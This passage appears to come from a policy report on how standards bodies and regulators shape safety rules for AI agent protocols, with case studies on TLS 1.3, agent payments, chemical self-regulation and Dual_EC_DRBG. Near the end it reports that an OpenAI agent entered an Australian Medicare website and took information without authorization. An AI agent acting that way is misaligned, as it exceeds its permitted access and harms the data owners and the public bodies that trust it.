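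Chiao and colleagues tested the prediction on 59 standards bodies, mostly in electronics, telecommunications and computing. They scored each body's friendliness to sponsors from zero to four, with one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by simple majority and dating from after 1995. A second score, from zero to two, measured the concessions each body demanded, based on its patent licensing rules and whether sponsors had to submit disputes to its own adjudicators.

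The two scores had a correlation of −0.53, so friendlier bodies did demand less. Bodies that required free patent licences averaged 0.6 points for friendliness, against 1.6 for the others. Chiao and colleagues counted compulsory licensing and patent assignment as equivalent to free licensing, but the first group was still only about 13% of the sample, or seven to eight bodies. Friendlier bodies also tended to work in more mature fields, which the researchers treat as a sign that the designs were more attractive.

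The sample was not random, and it left out bodies that had already failed. The result is reasonable evidence that sponsors with less to prove get easier terms, but it can't show whether the standards were safe, because the data include no measure of security.

### Safety for users and safety for everyone else

The formula for U has no term for people outside the network. Suppose a control inconveniences users by one point and spares outsiders five points of harm. Adding it to the design with an appeal of −1 lowers that appeal to −2, which cuts the chance of endorsement from 80% to 60%. The sponsor will leave the control out, and a body that cares only about users will agree. Dropping an existing control that users find annoying would count as a concession to them.

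A strict body in this model is therefore strict for the benefit of adopters. Like Spulber's market, competition between bodies does little for people who adopt nothing, such as those whose emails an agent leaks. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation can't improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and that partial regulation makes attractive ones worse for society. Those conclusions are hard to apply to agent protocols because the model includes only sponsors, certifiers and users.

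### The banks that wanted to read their own traffic

In a dispute over TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS, one standards body refused a request and another granted it. Older versions of TLS allowed a method called RSA key exchange, in which the client encrypts a fresh secret with the server's long-term public key. Anyone with the matching private key can recover that secret and decrypt the whole connection, even from a recording made years earlier. Many banks relied on this and put copies of their private keys on monitoring devices, which decrypted traffic as it crossed the bank's internal network.

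Anyone who stole the key could do the same, so the IETF removed the method from TLS 1.3. The client and server now use a procedure called Diffie-Hellman to agree on temporary secrets, which they then discard. As a result, a stolen long-term key can no longer be used to decrypt old recordings. This property, called forward secrecy, was optional in TLS 1.2.

In September 2016, Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a US financial industry group, asked the IETF's TLS working group to delay TLS 1.3. BITS represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. Kennedy wrote that these companies decrypted internal traffic to catch fraud, malware and data theft, and that the law required them to keep certain employees' communications in readable form. Kenny Paterson (2016), a cryptographer in the group, answered "no" and explained, "We're trying to build a more secure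 internet." By then the group was on its fifteenth draft and had dropped RSA key exchange about a dozen drafts earlier.

The request was late, but it had some substance. Kennedy pointed out that if a bank moved the monitoring of brokers onto the brokers' own computers, the brokers could disable it. EFF, a digital rights group, replied that a bank controls its own servers and can log data there, leaving out passwords and anything else it should never keep. But logging at the server doesn't always help. A compromised machine may fail to report an attack that is visible in the network traffic (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2024, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*). Each side was defending a security control that conflicted with the other's.

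Some IETF participants then proposed a workaround known as static Diffie-Hellman. The server would use the same private number, which is normally temporary, for every connection and share it with the monitoring devices. Clients would need no changes, and the connection would look like normal TLS 1.3 to them. The IETF decided not to standardise this either, so BITS took the idea to ETSI, one of three standards organisations that the European Union officially recognises.

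ETSI published eTLS, its variant of TLS 1.3, in October 2018. ETSI (2018) argued that companies unable to inspect TLS 1.3 traffic would fall back on older, less secure protocols. eTLS also put a notice in the server's certificate, so clients that checked for it could tell that others could read the connection.

The IETF's security directors objected most strongly to the variant's name. According to IETF (2018), ETSI had said the year before that it would not use "TLS" for its own work. The directors also argued that a fixed key made the variant "a qualitatively different protocol", although ordinary TLS 1.3 clients could connect to servers that used it. ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security (ETS). In Lerner and Tirole's terms, the sponsor had found a friendlier standards body but could no longer benefit from the stricter body's reputation.

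In *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management* (2018), Stephen Farrell accused ETSI of collecting proposals that the IETF had rejected as insecure and called it "easily open to capture". ETSI acknowledged industry's influence in its own announcement, which described its standards as "driven by industry need". In February 2019, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained an entry for the ETSI protocol. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-9191* (2019) rates the protocol's lack of forward secrecy as medium severity, at 5.9 out of 10.

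Some of the criticism did not apply to the uses ETSI described. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020) points out that in all three, an outside customer's connection uses ordinary TLS until it ends at a firewall or similar device. Only the connection inside the company uses the fixed key. EFF worried instead that public websites would adopt the weaker method, by accident or on purpose, and the ETSI design had no technical barrier to stop them.

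### What became of the variant

ETSI last revised ETS in August 2019, and the standard is still listed as active. Nobody appears to have published figures on its use, and scans of the public internet would miss most of it because it runs inside private networks. ETSI asked NIST, the US standards agency, to delay its TLS guidelines so that they could cover the variant, but NIST refused.

NIST later helped the banks through a project with JPMorgan Chase, U.S. Bank and several security companies to preserve inspection without changing TLS 1.3 or adopting an alternative standard. Souppaya and colleagues describe three methods. Servers can reuse Diffie-Hellman keys for a limited period or export the key for each session, or a device in the middle can decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic. The first method even allows a permanently fixed key, which is very close to what ETSI had standardised. The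 project's design adds secure storage and scheduled deletion of keys. The final guide (NIST, 2025), published in September, describes its solutions as "standards-compliant".

The strict standard, meanwhile, spread quickly. Holz, Amann and colleagues (2019), in *The Era of TLS 1.3*, found early support unprecedented for any version of TLS, much of it from large hosting services. *Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026) reports support at 75.3% of surveyed websites and attributes most of the remaining sites' lack of support to old operating systems.

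ETSI's choice therefore made a less secure standard available, but there is no sign that it made the public web less secure. Browser makers and hosting companies wanted the strict version, and the banks needed inspection only on their own networks. The alternative may even have made it easier for the IETF to keep the strict version, since companies that could use ETSI's standard had less reason to keep blocking the IETF's. That argument depends on the dissenters being few. If most websites had wanted inspection, ETSI's variant could have become the standard in practice.

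### Seven forums and what each can require

Sponsors of agent protocols have more forums to choose from than the banks did. The table shows how far along the five-step scale each forum can take a control without help from a customer, a court or another body. Three of them have played little part so far: the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for browsers and websites; the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS; and OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks.

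| Forum | Its part in agent safety | Highest step it can reach alone | What a product loses by failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAIF | Hosts MCP and A2A | Required and tested, for MCP's official kits | A kit can lose its place in the top tier |
| IETF | OAuth, TLS and other underlying protocols | Required | Nothing directly |
| W3C | How agents interact with browsers and websites | Required, with shared tests | Nothing directly |
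| OpenID Foundation | Sign-in standards built on OAuth | Required and tested, usually by the product's own maker | A certification listing |
| FIDO Alliance | Passkeys, and now agent sign-in and payments | Required and tested, by outside laboratories for some products | Certification |
| CoSAI | Shared security guidance | Recommended | Nothing |
| OWASP | Lists of risks and advice on testing | Recommended | Nothing |

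These bodies are only partly rivals. The AAIF's protocols use the IETF's OAuth, and MCP's issuer check was an IETF standard before Lauber proposed it for MCP. OWASP's advice can become binding if a customer writes it into a contract. A company that dislikes one body's rule can't always get a substitute from another, because a list of risks can't replace a protocol.

The choice of standards body matters most where none has an established claim to the subject. The clearest current case is payments by AI agents, where several powerful sponsors introduced their own designs at almost the same time.

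### How does a shop know that a person agreed?

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to buy running shoes for less than $100 and then goes to bed. The shop receives an order from software and needs to know that the agent is genuine and that a person agreed to the purchase. It will also want evidence if the customer complains the next day.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), released in September 2025, relies on digitally signed statements called mandates. If the customer is present, they sign the final basket, including the items and the price. If they are away, they sign conditions in advance, such as a type of shoe and a $100 limit, and the agent may buy only within those conditions. Anyone who handles the payment can check the signature, which becomes invalid if the mandate is later changed.

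OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released their Agentic Commerce Protocol the same month. In the protocol's original version, the customer confirms the purchase inside ChatGPT, and a payment company then issues a token that works only for one shop, up to a set amount and for a short time. This limits the damage if somebody steals the token. But the shop has to trust OpenAI that the customer confirmed the purchase, because it doesn't receive a statement signed by the customer.

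The card networks started from different problems. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, has the agent sign its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can distinguish an approved shopping agent from an unknown bot. The signature is weaker evidence of what the customer wanted, because an approved agent can still buy the wrong thing. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to record what the customer authorised. It is closer to Google's approach, and the FIDO Alliance says it is compatible with AP2.

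| Design | Main evidence the shop receives | What could still be in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The customer's signed basket or signed conditions | Whether the agent interpreted loose conditions sensibly |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A payment token limited to one shop and amount | Exactly what the customer saw and approved |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's signature | Whether the customer wanted this purchase |
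| Verifiable Intent | A record linking the purchase to the customer's authorisation | Whether the authorisation was specific enough |

Under any of these designs, who pays when a purchase goes wrong still depends on card network rules, contracts and consumer law. In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. If a thief takes over the assistant and orders a television, that limit should apply, and the bank and the shop settle the rest under the card network's rules.

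A mistake by the agent is harder to resolve. If it buys the wrong item, such as hiking boots for $95, the customer may not be able to dispute the purchase as unauthorised, because they did authorise the agent to shop. If it spends $140, AP2's signed conditions would show that it exceeded the customer's limit, but they would not by themselves give the customer, the bank or the shop a right to recover the money from the assistant's maker. Under the OpenAI and Stripe design, the shop remains the seller and handles refunds and disputes as it would for any other order, so it may be the first to bear the cost of an error it could not have prevented.

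Stronger evidence can also work against the customer. A signed basket helps a shop defeat a false complaint, but also helps it just as much against a customer who approved a confusing screen without reading it. The rules for what the screen must show therefore matter as much to the customer as the signature. The card networks could also make whoever skipped the signed evidence pay for disputed purchases, as they did with shops that lacked chip terminals.

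### Why Google took its payment protocol to FIDO

On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance announced that it would develop standards for agent sign-in and payments, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the authentication group, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Although OpenAI helps lead the sign-in work, its own commerce protocol is not among the contributions FIDO named.

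FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two designs as a foundation for a FIDO standard, which members will evaluate and develop further. A company that implements AP2 today therefore can't assume that FIDO's involvement makes its product certified. Outside FIDO, the designs are already becoming part of the wider agent ecosystem. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant's agent that negotiates with suppliers through A2A, reads its stock through MCP, checks out through the UCP protocol and uses AP2 for the payment.

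Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, which specialises in hosting open-source projects, and AP2 to FIDO, which certifies security products. Lerner and Tirole's model offers a plausible reason. Banks and shops can lose money on a bad payment and can't easily judge a new signature scheme themselves, so they need more convincing than a developer trying out A2A. On this account, Google gave up some control over AP2 so that a more credible body would judge it. But Google might have chosen FIDO only because the card networks were already members.

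If this reading is right, competition between forums pushed the payment design towards stricter review, because Google needed the trust of people who could lose money. Cardholders are in a weaker position, since they have no vote in FIDO and few will ever compare mandate formats. Shops and banks will defend cardholders' interests only where they share them.

### MCP and A2A under one roof

A2A joined the AAIF on 17 August 2026 with the backing of more than 150 organisations, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The move removed less competition than it might seem to, because A2A was already a Linux Foundation project and the two protocols do different jobs, so companies rarely have to choose between them. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) presented the attraction as convenience, since companies could mix agents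 and tools from different suppliers without building each connection themselves.

Having both protocols in one foundation could help with controls that have to work across them. Suppose a travel agent passes a booking to an airline's agent through A2A, and the airline's agent then charges a card through an MCP server. A spending limit set by the customer protects them only if it carries through both steps. Two separate foundations could agree on a format for passing the limit along, but a working group inside one foundation should find it easier. Sharing a foundation would also let a badly designed format spread through both protocols at once.

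The effect of consolidation on the foundation's bargaining power is less clear. Lerner and Tirole show that sponsors must concede more than they would like when they have few certifiers to choose from. But Chiao and colleagues found that the link between friendliness to sponsors and concessions was weaker in fields with fewer bodies. Their theory allows a friendly body to demand more than a strict one when choice is limited, because the friendly body needs large concessions to make a weak design credible, while the strict body's approval is persuasive enough without them.

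The AAIF could require, for example, a tested authorization scheme from every new project. But most of the companies that would have to agree are sponsors themselves, and for now Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto new admissions. A company with a safer rival to MCP might therefore need approval from the firms whose protocol it hopes to replace. It could go elsewhere, but would then lack the AAIF's connections to the main AI assistants.

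A company that takes a proposed rule to another standards body may also meet the same companies there. Google, OpenAI and Amazon (through its cloud division, AWS) appoint people to the AAIF's governing board, and employees of all three companies help lead FIDO's authentication group. Visa, whose employee co-chairs FIDO's payments work, joined the AAIF as a gold member in the summer of 2026, according to AI Engineer. The banks that left the IETF found different members at ETSI and a different view of their problem, but a company that failed to get a rule through the AAIF would find fewer new participants at FIDO.

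## What changes when a regulator stands behind the consortium?

A company that cannot get a safety rule through the AAIF or FIDO can also take it to a government. Legislators, courts and public purchasers can act without the consortium's consent. In the five-firm example, what the least willing member would get if the talks failed largely determined how strong the standard could be. Governments have four main ways to change what that member would get.

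| Mechanism | What a company risks by refusing a control | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of law | A stricter rule later, written by somebody else | Companies stop believing the threat |
| Legal duty to follow a standard | Fines, or exclusion from the market | The rule is narrow or goes out of date |
| Government purchasing | Sales to public agencies | Other buyers don't ask for the control |
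| Liability | Compensation after an accident | Victims cannot trace or prove the cause |

Purchasing, one of the four mechanisms, has a mixed record. The US government's OSI mandate had little effect, but its HTTPS mandate, which worked with the browsers people already had, succeeded.

### How much a threat is worth

In the earlier example of five firms, a protocol of strength 1 is in universal use and the network is worth 10. Suppose a law of strength 7 may follow if the talks fail, but any agreement prevents it. If the talks fail, the firm that wants a standard of strength 2 gets 9 without the law and 5 with it. At even odds it expects 7, so it will accept any standard up to strength 5.

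| Chance of a law if talks fail | Strongest standard the least willing firm accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 5 |
| Certain | 7 |

The threat also makes the stricter firms more demanding. At even odds, the firms that want 7 and 9 will reject anything below 4 because they would rather leave the outcome to the legislature.

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model such threats as coming from consumers, who can win a law only by organising, which is costly. Firms restrain themselves just enough that organising isn't worthwhile. If a law would be worth 8 to consumers and a campaign would cost them 3, firms can prevent the campaign by volunteering measures worth 5. If organising cost only 1, firms would have to offer 7. People whose emails an agent has leaked are scattered and may not know about the leak, so organising would be hard for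 them and a consortium would not have to offer them much.

Maxwell and colleagues also present evidence that a greater threat of regulation led firms to release smaller amounts of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat by membership in conservation groups, which could also reflect customers or employees who care about pollution. Companies may have other reasons to cut pollution voluntarily. Lyon mentions in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that pollution may be a sign of inefficient production, in which case reducing it also saves money.

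### When the chemical industry policed itself

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the US public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

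Those practices covered what a company should set up, such as a waste-reduction plan, but not how much waste it had to cut. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used the reports of toxic releases that US factories must file, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's releases with what they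 would expect from its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members by this relative measure. The gap was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale with a standard deviation of about 0.4. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, although that test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

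A before-and-after comparison gave a clearer result. From 1990, non-members cut their total weighted releases about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members cut theirs only about 2 points a year faster. This difference remained significant with the same controls.

King and Lenox argue that membership gave companies a form of insurance. After an accident, a member could point to the programme as evidence that it followed accepted practice, and outsiders had trouble telling which members had made real changes. Public pressure may then have shifted to non-members, which would explain why they improved faster.

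Members' slower progress in the study has other possible explanations. They may have reported their releases more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start, or they may already have made the cheapest cuts. The main models also explained less than 7% of the variation between companies from year to year. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

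The US nuclear industry's self-regulation had a better reputation. Its institute inspected power plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut them down. The institute twice passed its findings to the commission, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown order. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", although the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition.

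Responsible Care now requires companies to have third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, traces several of the difficulties with self-regulation, including free riding, to the fact that failures often harm the whole industry, not just individual companies.

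When a company advertises support for MCP, buyers can't tell from that claim which optional controls the product uses or whether anyone has tested them. Buyers learned about as little from a company's Responsible Care membership in 1995.

### A browser signal with and without a law

Do Not Track was a short message that a browser could send with each request to ask a website not to track the user. In December 2010, the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed the idea, and members of Congress soon introduced bills to require it. The W3C set up a working group in 2011. In February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the main US advertising associations, promised at a White House event to respect a browser signal.

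The working group could not agree on what counted as tracking or which data advertisers could still collect. Its members also argued about defaults. When Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless users turned it off, advertisers objected that a default did not express the user's choice. The bills stalled, and the alliance left the group in September 2013. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 without a full standard, citing a lack of adoption.

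Advertisers lost very little by refusing to honor Do Not Track. A website that ignored it still worked in every browser, and by 2013 Congress no longer looked likely to act. Do Not Track never got past "expressible" on the five-step scale.

In October 2020, a coalition of browser makers, publishers and privacy groups introduced Global Privacy Control, which works in almost the same way. This time, California law backed the signal. Residents already had the right to stop businesses from selling their personal data, and state regulations required businesses to treat a browser signal as a request to stop. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including one that it had ignored the signal.

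The law also removed the need to agree on a meaning for "tracking", which the W3C group had disputed for years. Global Privacy Control lets users tell a business not to sell or share their personal data, and California's statute defines "sell" and "share".

Many websites still don't fully comply. A team led by Sebastian Zimmeck at Wesleyan University tested websites in 2023 and 2024 and found that fewer than half of those it could assess fully applied the signal. Most people also used browsers that had no built-in way to send it. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring browsers to offer one from January 2027.

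Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control make an unusually good comparison because the technology hardly changed and many of the same companies had to respond to both. A site that ignores Global Privacy Control today risks a fine rather than just the criticism it would have risked for ignoring Do Not Track in 2013. The comparison isn't perfect, because public concern about privacy also grew in the years between the two signals.

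### Signed phone calls and the robocalls that remain

Fraudsters can make a telephone display a number that isn't theirs, such as a bank's. The IETF and telephone industry bodies developed a remedy called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's phone company adds a digital signature to the call and the recipient's company checks it. The signature comes with one of three ratings:

- **A:** the company knows the customer and knows that they may use the number.
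- **B:** the company knows the customer but cannot vouch for the number.
- **C:** the company knows only where the call entered its network, as with many calls from abroad.

Phone companies had little reason to be the first to sign calls, because each would pay for equipment that mainly protected other companies' customers. Under the TRACED Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to sign calls on the internet-based parts of their networks by the end of June 2021. It gave many smaller companies up to two more years.

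Since September 2021, the FCC has also barred phone companies from accepting calls directly from domestic providers missing from a federal database of anti-robocall plans. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 providers from the database. Apple used a similar power against long-lived website certificates, but it needed other browser makers to follow, while the FCC's rule bound every phone company at once.

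Adoption has been broad, but many calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus, a telecommunications software company, found that only about 40% of the calls it measured at the end of 2024 arrived with a signature. Older equipment cannot carry the signature, and the mandate exempted networks that still used that equipment. A call that crosses one of these networks arrives unsigned even if the caller's phone company followed the rules.

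The effect on unwanted calls is hard to establish. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, 50.5 billion in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. Its count includes wanted calls, such as pharmacy reminders. But complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. Fewer fraudulent calls may have gotten through, but people may also have stopped reporting them.

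STIR/SHAKEN shows which company vouched for a call, so investigators can trace it. It was never likely to stop robocalls by itself, because a fraudster who rents a genuine number can still receive the highest attestation level, A. A rule that every MCP tool must have a verified publisher would have the same limitation.

### Three of thirteen rules for household devices

In 2016, a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices, largely by trying about 60 common factory-set usernames and passwords. The British government responded in 2018 with a voluntary code of 13 guidelines for consumer devices. ETSI developed the code into a European standard, EN 303 645, which it published in June 2020 with 33 requirements and 35 recommendations.

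British law made a small part of this compulsory on 29 April 2024. A manufacturer that sells connected consumer products in the UK must now:

1. give each product a unique password or have the user choose one;
2. publish a way to report security problems;
3. state how long the product will receive security updates.

The law makes only the first three guidelines in the 2018 code mandatory, and these are cheap to meet and easy to check. The other ten, which include encrypting communications and storing credentials securely, remain voluntary. The law sets no minimum period for updates, so a company may support a camera very briefly as long as it states the period. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

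One of the rules requires device makers to provide a public way to report security problems. In surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, about 10% of makers had one in 2018. The share had risen to about 27% by 2022, after ministers had announced the law but before it took effect, and was still well below half in 2024. The surveys cover manufacturers around the world, some of which may not sell in Britain, so they probably understate compliance there.

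The British case suggests that legislators choose from what a standards body has already written, and that they tend to take the parts an inspector can verify from the outside. If an agent standard already contained a precise, testable rule on approving deletions, legislators could adopt it, but they couldn't do the same with a requirement as vague as "proper access controls."

### When the government weakened the standard

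Governments can have their own reasons to want weak security. Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can often work out the secret keys. In 2006 NIST approved four methods for generating them. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that both protects government communications and intercepts foreign ones.

The method uses two published points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step the generator takes a secret number r and does two things:

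- It outputs most of the x-coordinate of the point rQ, dropping 16 bits.
- It uses the x-coordinate of the point rP to produce its next secret.

If whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, they can predict the generator's output, which nobody without d can do. They take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to recover rQ, and multiply it by d. The result, d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP, reveals the generator's next secret and every number that follows.

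Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in August 2007. NIST kept the method anyway. Its standard explained how developers could generate their own points, but a product that used Dual_EC_DRBG had to use the published ones to get the certification that federal buyers required. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

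In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described NSA efforts to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knows d. But in 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its firewall software, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced Q with a point of their own.

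Certification and purchasing helped spread a suspect control here, just as they can spread a good one. Outside cryptographers found the problem about a year after publication, but the control stayed in the standard because nobody had both the power and the will to remove it until the leaks embarrassed NIST. The best safeguard against a repeat is probably a rule that lets independent experts force a public answer to a serious objection. Neither federal certification nor MCP's governance guarantees this.

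### What governments have done about agents

The table shows the main measures on AI agents in December 2026 and whether each would change a reluctant consortium member's fallback options.

| Measure | Status | Does it change the fallback? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's guidance on agents | Voluntary | Only if contracts require it |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | Apply from December 2027 | Yes, for agents in those uses |
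| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Main duties apply from December 2027 | Yes, for basic product security |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products sold from 9 December 2026 | Partly, for harm to consumers |
| California and New York laws on frontier developers | In force, and due in January 2027 | Very little |
| California's limit on blaming the AI | In force since January 2026 | Partly, through the courts |
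| Australia's planned regulator | Announced | Only as a threat so far |

### NIST's guidance

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative aims to support industry-led standards, community-developed open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST thus presented itself as a supporter of the consortia rather than a regulator that would overrule them.

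NIST began mostly by asking questions. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the agency requested information on agent security, announced listening sessions on obstacles to adoption and sought comments on a concept paper about agent identity, with deadlines in March and April. In that paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked companies what support they were seeing for MCP.

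The answers have informed a series of blog posts. In one, NIST warned developers against returning to outdated security practices as they hurry to deploy agents, and recommended building on existing identity standards. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

NIST has also published more formal documents that bear on agents. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and the defences against them, with comments due by 18 December. The draft contains no requirements for agent protocols, but its shared vocabulary could help people write precise ones later.

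The most detailed advice is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. (US agencies have begun to use "super intelligence" for what they previously called AI.) The document tells organisations to give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list where possible, and build ways to stop them quickly. After an incident, organisations should preserve the evidence and inform the government and anyone affected.

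All ten practices are voluntary and intended mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A developer who ignores them faces no penalty from NIST, so the practices don't change a reluctant AAIF member's fallback.

AWS, Google and Microsoft all sell to the US government and sit on the AAIF's governing board. If federal agencies refused to buy agents that could not produce an approval record, these companies would have to build that feature anyway and would have less reason to oppose it in MCP.

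### European law and the standards behind it

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how people use them. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that tidies a company's files usually is not. Suppliers of high-risk systems must, among other things, design them to keep logs automatically and to let a person oversee and stop them. These are two of the controls on which MCP has made the least progress.

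The Act leaves the technical details largely to harmonised standards, which recognised European bodies write at the European Commission's request. These standards are formally voluntary, and a company can comply in another way. But if it follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements, which gives companies a strong reason to use the standard.

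The first of these appeared recently. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the listing of EN 18286:2026, which covers how suppliers of high-risk AI manage quality. A quality management standard can require a company to have a procedure for human oversight, but it does not define a message that lets one company's tool request approval from another company's user.

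The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the main high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and others in August 2028. The duties for the eight listed categories of use, including human oversight, did not change.

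The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the standards were late. This gives the writers of harmonised standards some influence over when the law takes effect, even if none of them intends to slow it down. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the drafting of these standards more open.

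Despite its late start, the AI Act changes the bargaining for some companies. A supplier of recruitment agents must pay for logging and human oversight whether or not MCP requires them, so it would prefer a shared format, which is cheaper than building one for each customer. A company that sells only coding agents gains nothing from a shared format and could still object.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to more of these companies, because it sets security requirements for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the standard on 18 November. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to sell products with secure default settings and check the third-party components they use. Free open-source software faces much lighter requirements, so most of the burden falls on companies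 that build it into commercial products.

In the dispute over MCP's launch commands, Anthropic told host developers to provide their own safeguards. The law likewise puts responsibility on the maker of the finished product. But every developer who faces a fine for an unsafe product has a reason to demand safer defaults in MCP's official kits, so a legal duty on products could put pressure on the protocol even if the law doesn't mention it.

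Liability could add to that pressure. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not data used for professional purposes. If an agent deletes a customer's family photographs, the customer might have a claim, but a company that loses its sales records would have to rely on its contract.

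### American proposals

The US has no federal law that sets safety requirements for agent protocols. Senators introduced two AI bills in September 2025. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under product liability rules, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require the most advanced systems to go through a federal testing programme. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced.

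California and New York have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. Both laws concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. They would rarely cover an agent that deletes a customer's records, so they hardly change the fallback for most of the controls in MCP.

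A less prominent California law, AB 316, may matter more. Also in force since January 2026, it prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Victims must still prove the rest of their case, but an assistant's maker can no longer escape a claim by arguing that the model deleted the records on its own. This makes a missing approval step harder to defend.

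In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for federal legislation to override them. As long as companies think these efforts might succeed, they will discount the threat of state law, much as advertisers discounted the threat of regulation behind Do Not Track.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics and took information without authorization. The company told the government in September. The incident led to plans for a law rather than calls for better voluntary practice. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that month that new rules might require AI companies to disclose security breaches.

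The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. It argued that because the market rewards companies for building more capable systems quickly, regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety.

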